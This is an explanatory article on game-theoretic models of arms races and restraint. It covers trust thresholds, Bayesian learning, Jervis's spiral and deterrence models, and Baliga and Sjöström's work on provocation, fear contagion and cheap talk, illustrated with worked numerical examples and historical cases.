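# Incomplete information and trust in formal models of arms restraint

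## Games of restraint with private information

In an arms race, two hostile powers compete over a long period to build up their military capability. Formal models of arms restraint are mathematical accounts of when such rivals will refrain from building a weapon, and when they will build it even though both would prefer that neither did. Most of these models come from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Restraint is difficult in large part because a government that would gladly leave a weapon unbuilt cannot see its rival's intentions, arsenals or laboratories, and has to decide based on an estimate.

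The oldest model in the field does not include states' estimates. In 1919 the Quaker physicist Lewis Fry Richardson published a pair of equations in which each country's arms grow in response to the other's. The first is dx/dt = ky − ax + g, and the equation for y matches it. Here x and y are the two arms levels, k is the strength of the reaction, a is the "fatigue" that a country's own arms cause, and g is a fixed grievance. As Fearon (2011) points out in *Arming and Arms Races*, the states in these equations react automatically and make no decisions. Richardson said the equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think" (quoted in Smith (2020), *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*).

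### Temptation and trust

After the Second World War, game theorists studied the decision whether to arm. In the simplest game, two rivals choose once, at the same time, whether to arm or restrain themselves. Each rival's choice depends on how they both rank the four possible results. The payoffs below come from *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020), which tested a model of trust in the laboratory. In each cell, the first number is the payoff of the player choosing the row, and the second is the rival's.

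The first game is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Arm** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Arming yields 2 instead of 1 if the rival restrains itself, and 0 instead of −1 if the rival arms. Arming is therefore better whatever the rival does, so both players arm and get 0, although mutual restraint would have given each of them 1. More information would not change this, because a player who knew the rival would restrain itself would still arm to get 2, the largest payoff in the game. Only different payoffs, or repeated play with no fixed end, can alter the result.

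In the stag hunt two of the numbers change places:

| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| **Arm** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

The name "stag hunt" comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any one of them can leave and catch a smaller animal alone. In the arms version, mutual restraint is the best result for both players. Each player does best by matching the other's choice, so mutual restraint and mutual arming are both equilibria, meaning that neither player would gain by changing its choice alone. A player has no incentive to exploit its rival's restraint and arms only if it expects the rival to arm.

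Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, distinguishes the prisoner's dilemma from the stag hunt by the players' motives. The prisoner's dilemma contains "offensive as well as defensive incentives to defect", while the stag hunt contains only defensive ones. Those are enough to undermine cooperation, because a hunter may doubt that the others understand the situation, can control themselves, or trust everyone else. Voicing such a doubt makes the others more likely to leave, which gives the hunter more reason to leave first.

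It can be hard to tell which game a government believes it is playing. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on rival railway building near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer reasoned that Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage by building alone, would be much worse off if only Russia built, and would merely have wasted money if both did. The writer concluded that Britain should build, but did not mention the case in which neither side built. Jervis judged that this omission strongly biased the analysis. It also makes the memorandum impossible to classify as either game, because the two games differ in whether a player prefers mutual restraint to arming alone.

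Both tables show only the motives for a single choice, and a model of a whole arms race needs more than that. Fearon objects that the prisoner's dilemma, even in its repeated form, leaves out weapons that accumulate from year to year and the decision to attack.

### What a rival may hide

In the games so far, each player has known the other's payoffs. Real rivals may hide their aims, capabilities and actions. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, illustrate all three with Sparta's view of Athens before the Peloponnesian War. Sparta could not be sure whether the Athenian leaders wanted to dominate the Peloponnese or how strong their navy was. It could also have mistaken an aggressive act by a junior Athenian commander for Athenian policy.

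Incomplete information is uncertainty about what a rival wants or has. Game theorists use the same methods for both, but the practical questions differ, since a state may be confident that its rival would honour mutual restraint and still not know how close the rival is to a working weapon. Imperfect monitoring is uncertainty about what a rival is doing or has just done, and models of it include a signal of the rival's action that comes with some error or delay. Acemoglu and Wolitzky add that when a player cannot tell how its rival interpreted the player's past conduct, the two may disagree about who started a quarrel.

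Hidden preferences were long an obstacle to game theory, because a player who does not know a rival's payoffs cannot predict the rival's choice and so cannot work out its own best reply. According to the lecture notes *Games and Information*, John Harsanyi solved this problem in three papers published in 1967 and 1968, which followed a series of studies financed by the United States government. The work was directly connected with arms control, as Harsanyi and other leading game theorists advised the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from 1966 to 1968, according to the encyclopedia entry *Harsanyi, John Charles*.

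Harsanyi's solution was to suppose that each player is one of several types. According to the online economics library Econlib, a type consists of a player's possible preferences and the probabilities the player assigns to the other players' types. Each player knows its own type but has only a prior about its rival's, meaning the probability it assigns to each type before observing anything.

Models of arms restraint usually need only two types of player. A trustworthy type has the preferences of the stag hunt: it prefers mutual restraint to arming while its rival shows restraint. An untrustworthy type has the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma and, in a game played once, always arms. Trust is the probability that a player assigns to its rival being trustworthy. A trustworthy player knows its own payoffs but not which of two games it is in. If its rival is also trustworthy, they are in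 a stag hunt, where mutual restraint is possible. If its rival is untrustworthy, the only equilibrium is mutual arming.

The prior comes from outside the model. It need not be accurate, but in the standard version both sides must know what it is, and each must know that the other knows. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that the prior often comes from past violence, and they cite research on Uganda in which exposure to ethnic conflict in the early 2000s lowered people's trust in others generally. The models also usually hold a player's type fixed, but Jervis cautions that a state content with the status quo today may later have new leaders or new ambitions, and that its present government cannot bind the next one.

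### The trust threshold

The trust that restraint requires depends on the payoffs. Suppose a trustworthy player has the stag hunt payoffs: 2 from mutual restraint, 1 from arming alone, 0 from mutual arming and −1 from restraint alone. Let *t* be its trust in the rival, and suppose a trustworthy rival would restrain itself while an untrustworthy one would arm.

- Restraint yields 2 with probability *t* and −1 with probability 1 − *t*, an average of 3*t* − 1.
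- Arming yields 1 with probability *t* and 0 with probability 1 − *t*, an average of *t*.

Restraint is at least as good as arming when 3*t* − 1 is at least *t*, or when *t* is at least one half. As the table shows, restraint yields 1 more than arming against a trustworthy rival and 1 less against an untrustworthy one. Because the possible gain and loss are equal, the player needs at least even odds that the rival is trustworthy.

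The amounts need not be equal. Let *L* be the loss from exploitation, that is, how much worse it is to be the only one who held back than to have armed along with the rival. If the other payoffs stay as they are, the threshold becomes *L*/(1 + *L*):

| Payoff from restraint alone | Loss from exploitation (*L*) | Trust needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 50% |
| −3 | 3 | 75% |
| −9 | 9 | 90% |
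| −99 | 99 | 99% |

A player in the last row who is 98% sure of its rival's good intentions will still arm. Jervis held that this fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma (in which one state's efforts to make itself safe make others less safe) more strongly than anything else. He compared it to the position of a hunter who will starve if he goes without food that day, and who may chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. In the American dispute over the hydrogen bomb, the two camps could have agreed about Soviet intentions and still reached opposite conclusions, because they disagreed about how much harm a Soviet lead would do. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive such a lead, while advocates thought it would make catastrophe almost certain.

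A stronger temptation to arm also raises the threshold. If arming alone yields 1.5 instead of 1, with the original loss of 1, a trustworthy player gains only 0.5 by matching the other's restraint instead of arming, and the trust it needs rises to two thirds. At a payoff of 1.9, it rises to about 91%. If arming alone yields more than 2, the player is an untrustworthy type and will arm however much it trusts the other.

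Acemoglu and Wolitzky give the general formula in terms of mistrust, the probability that the rival is untrustworthy. They scale the payoffs so that mutual restraint is worth 1 and mutual arming 0, and write *g* for the payoff from arming alone and −*l* for the payoff from restraint alone. Restraint is possible if mistrust is at most (1 − *g*)/(1 − *g* + *l*). Halving Yoder and Haynes's payoffs puts them on this scale, with *g* and *l* both equal to one half, and the formula again gives a threshold of one half.

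The threshold bears on an old dispute in international relations. Under the formula, a player with some trust and a moderate loss from exploitation does better by taking the risk. Offensive realists, as Yoder and Haynes describe them, hold instead that states can never be confident of each other's intentions and must therefore act as if every rival were hostile, however unlikely that may be. The formula does not support this as a general rule, but it does support it when the loss is enormous, so the dispute is partly about how large the loss is.

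Restraint requires both players' trust to reach the threshold, and even then it is not guaranteed. If everybody knows that the first player is trustworthy, but the first player's trust in the second is too low, the first player arms out of fear. The second foresees this and arms too, even if it is trustworthy. When trust is high on both sides, mutual arming is still an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, since each player arms if it expects the other to. Yoder and Haynes set aside the corresponding equilibrium of their own game, arguing that players with enough trust would be unlikely to settle on the worse of two available results. This assumes something about how people coordinate that the payoffs alone do not justify.

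### Learning from a rival's conduct

Players can revise their trust when they observe something. The tool for this is Bayes' rule. Let *p* be the probability that a trustworthy rival would produce a given observation, and *q* the probability that an untrustworthy one would. After the observation, trust moves from *t* to

*tp* / (*tp* + (1 − *t*)*q*).

Suppose that trust stands at two thirds, that a trustworthy rival restrains itself, and that an untrustworthy rival arms. Monitoring is imperfect: observers mistake restraint for arming one time in four, though they never miss actual arming. A report now arrives that the rival is arming. Out of twelve such rivals eight would be trustworthy, and two of those eight would produce a false report. The other four would be untrustworthy, and all four would produce a true one. Of the six rivals with a report against them, two are trustworthy, so trust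 falls to one third. (A report of restraint would have raised it to certainty, since only a trustworthy rival can give rise to one.)

The fall matters because it takes trust below the threshold of one half. Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyse a game of this kind, in which one player moves first and the other responds to a possibly mistaken report. With the stag hunt payoffs, a trustworthy first mover whose own trust is two thirds will restrain itself despite the danger of a false report. It needs a trust of only four ninths, less than in the simultaneous game, because arming first would certainly provoke the rival to arm. Yet one time in four a trustworthy second mover will mistake that restraint for arming and arm in response, even though neither player wanted this result or made an error of reasoning.

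How much an observation reveals depends on how differently the types behave. In a separating equilibrium the types act differently, so anyone who sees a player's choice clearly learns that player's type. The simultaneous game has such an equilibrium when trust on both sides is at least one half. In it, trustworthy players restrain themselves and untrustworthy ones arm. In a pooling equilibrium all types act alike, so *p* equals *q* and trust is unchanged under Bayes' rule.

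Pooling on restraint can occur when the game has a later round, as in the two-round reassurance game in Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), because an untrustworthy player may hold back at first in order to exploit its rival afterwards. In intermediate cases, untrustworthy players restrain themselves only some of the time. For example, if trust starts at one third, and untrustworthy players restrain themselves half the time while trustworthy ones always do, observing restraint raises trust only to one half.

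When trust is below the threshold, the trustworthy and untrustworthy types pool on arming, even in a game with only one round. If two trustworthy rivals are in this position, each sees the other arm but learns nothing about its type, because either type would have armed.

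## What an arms build-up tells a rival: the spiral and deterrence models

Governments tend to read a rival's new weapons as evidence of what the rival wants, even though low trust can make a build-up uninformative. They also choose their own weapons partly for the impression these will make. In 1976 the political scientist Robert Jervis set out two accounts of how this goes wrong, the spiral model and the deterrence model, which imply opposite policies.

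### Two opposite errors

In the spiral model, both states want only security. When one arms or makes threats to protect itself, the other takes this as aggression and arms too, which seems to confirm the first state's fears. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) also calls this the World War I model. The two states could have settled their differences, but each exaggerates the other's hostility and reinforces the other's error by relying on threats and neglecting conciliation. In the deterrence model, or World War II model, one state wants to expand and underestimates how ready the others are to fight. The defenders may encourage this mistake by offering compromises, which the expansionist state takes for weakness.

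Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that the two models share a structure. In both, a government adopts a policy that leads to war because it wrongly expects the policy to make its rival comply. The difference lies in the rival:

| | Rival wants only security | Rival wants to expand |
|---|---|---|
| **Firmness** | Frightens the rival, which arms in response | Deters the rival |
| **Conciliation** | Calms the rival | Emboldens the rival |

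Each model describes one column of this table, so Jervis saw the dispute between their supporters mainly as a disagreement about particular states' intentions and only secondarily as a clash of theories.

The disagreement mattered for nuclear policy. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Jervis considers whether the United States should have wanted Soviet missiles to be easy to destroy. The spiral model suggests that it should not, because a government that fears losing its missiles in a surprise attack has a reason to fire first. Deterrence theory suggests that it should, because a threat is more credible if the state making it can protect its own population, which is easier when it can destroy the adversary's missiles.

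Jervis thought that a government that cannot tell what its rival intends should look for a policy that will not fail disastrously if its guess is wrong. The government would make threats and show that it is willing to fight, while also reassuring the rival and paying attention to its interests. He conceded that neither officials nor academics had fully worked out how to do this.

He also thought that governments overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders who know that their own intentions are peaceful assume that others know it too. Richard Perle, later an American assistant secretary of defense, argued that the United States should build up its arms when in doubt about the Soviet Union, because the weapons would be necessary if the Soviet Union was aggressive and would only waste money if it was peaceful. This reasoning omits the possibility that the build-up would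 frighten a peaceful Soviet Union. In 1950, as American troops moved towards the Chinese border in Korea, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger of Chinese intervention, because he believed the Chinese understood that the Americans were no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders attributed it to unremitting hostility.

### Suspicion without bias

Examples like these make the spiral look like a psychological failing that better judgement could cure. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, Kydd (1997) built a model of two states to find out whether a build-up can raise suspicion when nobody is biased.

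1. Chance makes each state either trustworthy (a "security seeker", in Kydd's terms) or untrustworthy ("greedy"). Each state learns only its own type.
2. Each state privately gathers intelligence about its rival's type, which is right more often than wrong. A favourable report makes the state trusting and an unfavourable one makes it fearful. Neither state knows what the other's report said.
3. In the first round each state chooses whether to build weapons, and it may also attack.
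4. In the second round each state has seen whether its rival built, and chooses whether to attack. Striking first brings an advantage, without which two trustworthy states would be in no danger of war.

Each state is therefore unsure what its rival wants and whether its rival is afraid. Kydd needed the uncertainty about fear to produce a spiral. If trustworthy states were never afraid, only untrustworthy ones would build, so a build-up would prove bad intentions. If trustworthy states were always afraid enough to build, a rival would learn nothing from a build-up. In the spiral equilibrium, trustworthy states with a favourable report hold back, while fearful ones build along with the untrustworthy.

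Some illustrative numbers, which are not Kydd's, show the effect. Suppose that half of all states are untrustworthy and that intelligence is right three times in four. A trustworthy state knows that its rival's report about it will be wrong one time in four. So it expects a trustworthy rival to build one time in four, out of fear, and an untrustworthy rival to build every time. Bayes' rule then gives the following levels of trust:

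| Report about the rival | Trust before the first round | Trust if the rival builds | Trust if the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 75% | 43% | 100% |
| Unfavourable | 25% | 8% | 100% |

When a state has a favourable report, its trust in the rival starts well above the 50% threshold of the simplest stag hunt, but falls below it if the rival builds arms. This happens even though the state reasons correctly throughout and allows for the chance that the rival built out of fear.

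The spiral can occur without misperception, but misperception can make it worse. A government that shares Acheson's confidence that its rival cannot be afraid of it will treat a build-up as proof of bad intentions, and its trust will fall to zero instead of 43%. Without that error, its trust would still fall from 75% to 43%. Part of the remaining disagreement with Jervis is about words. Other course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reserve "spiral model" for conflicts that misperception fuels, and use "tragic spirals" for those that come from competition for security. Jervis wrote that each side's inability to understand the other accelerates the process, which is consistent with a slower spiral when both sides understand each other.

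In the numerical example, only one mutual build-up in 41 is a tragedy of this kind, between two trustworthy states. If intelligence is right nine times in ten, the figure drops to one in 281. Kydd similarly argued in a 2005 book that tragic spirals are probably a small proportion of observed conflicts, especially as information improves.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky dispute this for rivals who face each other repeatedly. If both sides can see when one of them has misread an action, two trustworthy rivals eventually convince each other of their intentions. If only the side that misread the action knows what it saw, a state that meets with hostility cannot tell whether its rival is untrustworthy or has misread something the state did. Conflict between trustworthy states can then occur with substantial probability even when misreadings are extremely rare. Kydd's model cannot capture this because it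 has only one round of building.

### Revealing intentions by holding back

Kydd also looked for conditions in which even fearful trustworthy states would hold back. Their restraint would then reveal their type, provided that untrustworthy states did not copy it. The restraint therefore has to carry some military risk, because an untrustworthy state would readily make a concession of no military value. If the risk is too great, however, a trustworthy state will not hold back either. Kydd found that weak states, and states for which arms racing and war are expensive, are especially likely to hold back as a signal. Although a weak state has little strength to spare, it has a great deal to lose from frightening a stronger rival.

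A state that is building up its arms cannot easily reassure a rival with words. In a 1907 interview with a reporter from the *Daily Telegraph*, the German emperor claimed that his navy was meant for use against Japan. According to Kydd, his claims only worsened relations with Britain.

The model leaves out the possibility that a rival will overlook restraint. In the table above, a rival's restraint is the most informative event, since it raises trust to certainty. Yet Jervis observed that people pay most attention to dramatic events, such as a crisis or the deployment of a new weapon, and that cooperative acts can look like nothing happening. The Soviet withdrawal of troops from Finland after the Second World War made little impression in the West. He added in 1988 that few officials or analysts had remarked on the absence of a Soviet strategic build-up in the preceding years. A state that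 holds back to reassure its rival may need to make sure the rival notices.

### The hawk's view

Kydd (2000), in *Arms races and arms control*, formalized the deterrence model, which he called the hawk perspective. He counted it among three major theories of arms races in American social science since the Second World War, along with the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the spiral model. Game theorists had given it the least attention of the three.

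Hawks see the defender's weakness as the danger, so they think an agreement that limits the defender's weapons may make war more likely. Jervis partly agreed. He held that even bitter enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, but that if one side is highly aggressive, good military policy will often be bad arms control. The end of the Cold War gave the hawks some support. Arms control made unprecedented progress while the Soviet system was liberalising, and Jervis attributed this more to those internal changes than to technical or intellectual advances.

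Fearon's model, in which states can build repeatedly and their weapons accumulate, contains a version of the hawk's problem. One state does not want new territory, the other values conquest, and both know this. The peaceful state wants to build to deter an attack. But if it is certain to build, the expansionist state gains nothing by building a large army, and if the expansionist state will not build, the peaceful one can save its money. Neither choice is stable, so in equilibrium each state builds with some probability. If only the peaceful state builds, the race ends peacefully. If only the expansionist state builds, it attacks or extorts concessions. If both build, they may reach a level at which neither can profit from attacking.

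In Fearon's model, the peaceful state arms more on average than the expansionist state, which often finds building pointless against a prepared rival. An observer who assumed that the state with the larger arsenal was the aggressor would therefore tend to pick the wrong state. In Kydd's spiral equilibrium, however, a build-up is a sound reason for suspicion because every untrustworthy state builds.

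### Complements and substitutes

The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström restated the dispute in terms of incentives. Decisions to arm are strategic complements if one side's arming makes the other more inclined to arm, and strategic substitutes if it makes the other more inclined to back down. Baliga and Sjöström (2012), in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, use a single game for both. The table gives the payoffs of the player choosing the row:

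| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 0 | −*d* |
| **Arm** | *μ* − *c* | −*c* |

Here *d* is the harm of being caught unarmed, *μ* is the benefit of being the only one armed, and *c* is the player's own cost of arming. Only the player knows *c*, which is its type. If the rival arms with probability *p*, a player that arms instead of restraining itself gains

*μ* − *c* + (*d* − *μ*)*p*.

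This gain rises with *p* when *d* is larger than *μ*, so the game has strategic complements, and falls with *p* when *d* is smaller, so the game has strategic substitutes.

Suppose a player's cost of arming is 2. If *μ* is 1 and *d* is 3, its gain from arming is 2*p* − 1, so it arms if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to arm, as in the stag hunt. If *μ* is 3 and *d* is 1, the gain is 1 − 2*p*, so it arms only if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to hold back, as in the game of chicken. Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, describe chicken as a model of preemption and deterrence, and the stag hunt as one in which mutual fear escalates into conflict.

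In the simplest model of trust, an untrustworthy player arms whatever its rival does, so threats cannot deter it. Deterrence works only on an untrustworthy player that would exploit a rival's restraint but prefers to back down when the rival is armed, and Chicken includes such players. Both of Baliga and Sjöström's games also include players whose cost of arming is so low that they always arm, and players whose cost is so high that they never do.

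Deterrence can matter even between players with stag hunt preferences, if they meet repeatedly. In the doctoral thesis *Arms Races and War*, Balsgaard (2016) modelled two states that repeatedly play the version of this game with strategic complements, choosing in each period whether to acquire nuclear weapons. A larger share of pacifist states, which never arm, makes restraint more likely in a single round because there is less to fear, but less likely in the repeated game. There, an aggressive state may hold back for fear of setting off an arms race, and that fear weakens when its rival is more likely to be a pacifist.

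### Provocation by a third party

Whether arming decisions are complements or substitutes determines who can stir up a conflict. Baliga and Sjöström add an extremist to one of the two countries, A. The extremist knows how costly A's leader finds arming, and can only make a costless public statement. The extremist is either a provocateur, who wants A's leader to arm, or a pacifist, who wants A's leader to hold back. Both types want B's leader to hold back, and everyone knows which type the extremist is.

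With strategic complements, a provocateur can cause a conflict. Let *μ* be 1 and *d* be 3 again, and let each leader's cost be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 6, also just for illustration. Without an extremist, each leader arms if its cost is below 1.5, which happens 25% of the time. In the equilibrium with a provocateur, the provocateur acts only when the cost of A's leader is between about 1.52 and 2. B's leader understands that a provocation means A will arm, and so arms too unless its own cost is above 3, which raises the probability that B arms to 50%. If A's leader has a cost of 1.8, it would have held back without the provocateur, but it now arms because arming is worthwhile once the chance that B will arm reaches 40%.

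The absence of a provocation also does some harm. B infers from it that A's leader is not one of the waverers, who would have held back if left alone, and the probability that B arms rises slightly above 25%. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the dog that did not bark in the Sherlock Holmes story. In the example, the provocateur raises the probability that both sides arm from about 6% to about 11% and lowers the probability that neither does from 56% to 49%. Leaders of every type in both countries, including those in A who would have armed anyway, would be better off without the provocateur.

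A pacifist has no influence in this game. The pacifist wants both leaders to hold back and would send the calming message whatever A's leader was like, so nobody would learn anything from it.

With strategic substitutes, the provocateur has no influence, because any message that made B more likely to arm would make A's leader more likely to back down, the opposite of what a provocateur wants. A pacifist, however, can now hold a peace rally that reveals that A's leader will back down. B's leader then becomes more aggressive, and A's leader backs down. This leaves A worse off and B better off, and may raise or lower the chance of peace.

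Baliga and Sjöström's main example of provocation is the December 2001 attack on the Indian Parliament by militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency. India mobilised for war, and Pakistan's president moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian border. The case illustrates the version with strategic complements but does not test it. The result also depends on how well the extremist knows A's leader. If the extremist misjudges that leader, only B may become more aggressive.

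Each leader wants the other to show restraint, whether or not they intend to show it themselves. Proposing that both sides ignore provocations therefore reveals nothing about a leader's intentions. A leader who does not respond to a provocation may also look weak at home. Baliga and Sjöström cite Jimmy Carter's election defeat after the Iranian hostage crisis as an example.

### What an observer would need to know

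Rising tension alone does not show which model applies. Threats and countermeasures between the United States and Japan escalated through the 1930s and ended in the attack on Pearl Harbor, which looks like a spiral. Jervis argued that these moves mostly revealed an existing incompatibility, since Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its domination of China, and the United States would rather fight than allow it. Historians disagree in the same way about the Seven Years' War. Patrice Higonnet held that nobody had wanted it and that France and Britain inadvertently turned a trivial dispute into a wide conflict. Geoffrey Blainey replied that mastery of North America had been at stake from the start.

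To settle such a case, an observer would have to know what the rival would have done under a different policy. In Baliga and Sjöström's game, that means knowing the rival's cost of arming and whether it would lose more by being caught unarmed than it would gain by being the only one armed. Military technology offers a partial clue. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2020) derive both kinds of game from a model of bargaining. The game has strategic complements when conflict does little harm and moving first brings a large advantage, and strategic substitutes otherwise. An observer may be able to judge the advantage of moving first from the weapons themselves, but how much conflict would hurt a government depends partly on what it is willing to suffer.

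The answer may also differ between the two sides of one conflict. Baliga and Sjöström cite research by David Jaeger and Daniele Paserman, which found that Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, while Israeli violence either had no effect on Palestinian violence or possibly deterred it.

Finally, the observer would have to know how the rival sees the observer's state, because fear and ambition can produce the same build-up. The historian Robert Seton-Watson thought that reading the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador in London during the Eastern crisis of the 1870s would have reassured even the most anti-Russian members of Disraeli's cabinet. Jervis replied that if a rival could read a government's telegrams, the government could use them to deceive, so the rival would have no reason to believe them.

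## How small doubts can cause an arms race, and when talk can stop it

In the trust calculations so far, a trustworthy player who would lose a moderate amount from being exploited could tolerate some doubt about its rival. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that a very small doubt can make an arms race certain once each player also considers how the rival will act on its own doubts. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1960 imagined an armed householder meeting an armed burglar at night. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

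### How a doubt spreads

The payoffs are those of Baliga and Sjöström's later model of provocation, with a private cost of arming *c*, a loss *d* from being outarmed and a gain *μ* from arming alone. With *d* at 10 and *μ* at 0.5, which are illustrative numbers, the player choosing the row gets:

| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 0 | −10 |
| **Arm** | 0.5 − *c* | −*c* |

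In this model, every player's cost of arming is below *d*, so any player who is certain that the rival will arm will arm too. Players whose cost is below *μ* always arm. All the others are trustworthy types, with the preferences of the stag hunt. In the later model, some players have costs so high that they never arm.

Let *F*(*c*) be the share of players whose cost is *c* or less, and suppose that costs are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 8. Then 6.25% of players always arm. A player who thinks the rival will arm with probability *p* arms if its own cost is below

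*μ*(1 − *p*) + *dp*.

When *p* is 6.25%, this cutoff is 1.09, so players with costs between 0.5 and 1.09 will arm as well. But everyone can work this out, which raises *p* to 14% and the cutoff to 1.80, and the reasoning continues:

| Step | Players arm if their cost is below | Share of players who arm |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 6% |
| 1 | 1.09 | 14% |
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.64 | 33% |
| 4 | 3.63 | 45% |
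| 5 | 4.81 | 60% |
| 6 | 6.21 | 78% |
| 7 | 7.88 | 98% |
| 8 | any cost | 100% |

A player can go through these steps of reasoning before anyone has acted. A player whose cost is 4 would hold back if the chance of the rival arming were below 37%. It knows that only one rival in 16 is bound to arm, but after four steps it has to expect 45% of rivals to arm, so it arms too.

Baliga and Sjöström's first theorem gives the condition under which the contagion reaches everyone. They call it the multiplier condition:

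*F*(*c*)*d* ≥ *c* for every *c*.

The left side is the loss a player should expect from staying unarmed if every player with a lower cost arms. If that loss is at least as large as the player's own cost, the player arms too. In the example, *F*(*c*)*d* is 1.25*c*, so the condition holds. Universal arming is then the only equilibrium for any *μ* above zero. If *μ* were 0.01, only one player in 800 would always arm, but the contagion would still reach everyone, after 23 steps instead of eight.

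If the condition fails and *μ* is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some players hold back. Suppose that *F*(*c*) is (*c*/8)³, which makes low costs rare. With *μ* back at 0.5, the first step moves the cutoff from 0.5 to only 0.502, where it practically stops. Part of the reason is that only one player in 4,096 now always arms, but the shape of the distribution matters too. If *μ* rises to 3.17, so that 6.25% of players always arm as before, the contagion still stops when about 13% of players arm. There are too few players with slightly higher costs to carry it further. (Universal arming remains an equilibrium in both cases, but it is no longer the only one.)

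The contagion also requires much uncertainty about costs. If 95% of players had costs between 3 and 5, a player with a cost of 3 would have little to fear from those with lower costs, and the condition would fail. Both players must also be uncertain about the other's cost. Suppose everyone in the first example knew one player's cost, and it was at least 1.09. That player could hold back, because only 6.25% of rivals are bound to arm. The other 94% could then hold back too, knowing they had nothing to fear.

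Baliga and Sjöström think such knowledge is hard to get. Even if two governments know a weapon's price, each may not know how much the other's leader values the prestige of having it, or what else that leader would like to spend the money on.

### Why anyone would listen

The players might try to avoid the race by talking first. Jervis's remark about the tsar's telegrams suggests that this would be useless, because a government that wants to deceive will say whatever an honest one would. The game theorist Robert Aumann made a similar objection about the stag hunt in 1990. Each player wants the other to hold back, whatever it plans to do itself, so an agreement to hold back "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness 2000, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*).

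The most obvious way of using messages fails because some players would misrepresent themselves. Suppose that players with low costs of arming said "Hawk" and players with high costs said "Dove". A Hawk message would reveal that its sender was likely to arm, and the rival would arm in response. Players with low costs would therefore rather say "Dove" as well. Baliga and Sjöström prove that, under the multiplier condition, such an arrangement leads to an arms race with certainty.

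Their second theorem gets round the objection by dividing the players into three groups. Very tough players have the lowest costs and include all those who always arm. Fairly tough players have somewhat higher costs, and normal players the highest. The fairly tough say "Hawk" and the other two groups say "Dove". What happens next depends on both messages:

| Messages | Result |
|---|---|
| Hawk and Hawk | Both restrain themselves |
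| Hawk and Dove | Both arm |
| Dove and Dove | Normal players restrain themselves, very tough players arm |

Two Hawks can trust each other because the players who always arm never say "Hawk".

Everyone wants the rival to hold back, as Aumann said, but all except those who always arm also want to know what the rival will do, so as to do the same. The groups weigh these two aims differently. "Dove" gives the best chance that the rival will hold back, but leaves a player unsure whether it faces a normal rival or a very tough one. "Hawk" makes the rival more likely to arm, but removes the doubt. In the example with costs spread evenly from 0 to 8 and *μ* at 0.5, the very tough are the 18% with costs below about 1.46, the fairly tough are the 21% with costs from there to 3.13, and the remaining 61% are normal. The average payoffs of one player from each group are:

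| Player | Cost of arming | Without talk | Saying "Dove" | Saying "Hawk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | 0.3 | −0.30 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| Fairly tough | 2.5 | −2.50 | −2.20 | −1.98 |
| Normal | 6 | −6.00 | −3.08 | −4.75 |

The very tough player will arm anyway and only wants an unarmed rival, so it poses as a dove. The normal player finds arming so expensive that it accepts the risk of meeting such an impostor. The fairly tough player dislikes that risk. It could pose as a dove and arm, but then it would pay for weapons every time, while saying "Hawk" spares it the expense when the other player also says "Hawk".

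This sorting also stops the contagion. After two Dove messages, a player knows that there is a 23% chance the rival is very tough and that the rival is otherwise normal. At that risk, only players with costs below 2.69 would want to arm. The players who would next arm out of fear are those with costs just above those of the very tough, but they have all said "Hawk" and are no longer possible rivals.

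In the example, talk raises the chance of mutual restraint from zero to 41%. If *μ* is 0.01, the chance rises to 85%, and it approaches certainty as *μ* approaches zero. Talk makes every player better off, whatever their cost.

Talk does not protect normal players from being deceived. With *μ* at 0.5, a very tough player arms against an unarmed normal one in 22% of meetings. Baliga and Sjöström show that any equilibrium in which talk prevents some arms races must include such cases, since a player who always arms would never willingly warn the rival. They compare the very tough player to Hitler, who in 1935 signed a naval accord limiting the German fleet to 35% of the British fleet's size and did not intend to respect it. Churchill's proposal of a "naval holiday" for 1913 was a sincere Dove message that met a hawkish reply, and an arms race followed. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union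 an evil empire and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. These cases illustrate the three strategies, but they do not show that leaders chose their words for the reasons in the model.

The theorem also does not show that talk will work whenever it could. There is always another equilibrium in which everybody ignores the messages. There is also one in which the same three groups talk but far more players say "Hawk", and mutual restraint occurs only about half the time even when *μ* is close to zero.

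In some situations, talk cannot help. If both sides know they are in a prisoner's dilemma, each will arm whatever the other says. Baliga and Sjöström expect talk to fail also where striking first brings a large advantage, because that makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely. Talk about intentions also doesn't solve the problem of a faulty warning system, which could lead a peaceful government to believe that an attack was under way.

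### Doubt about the situation itself

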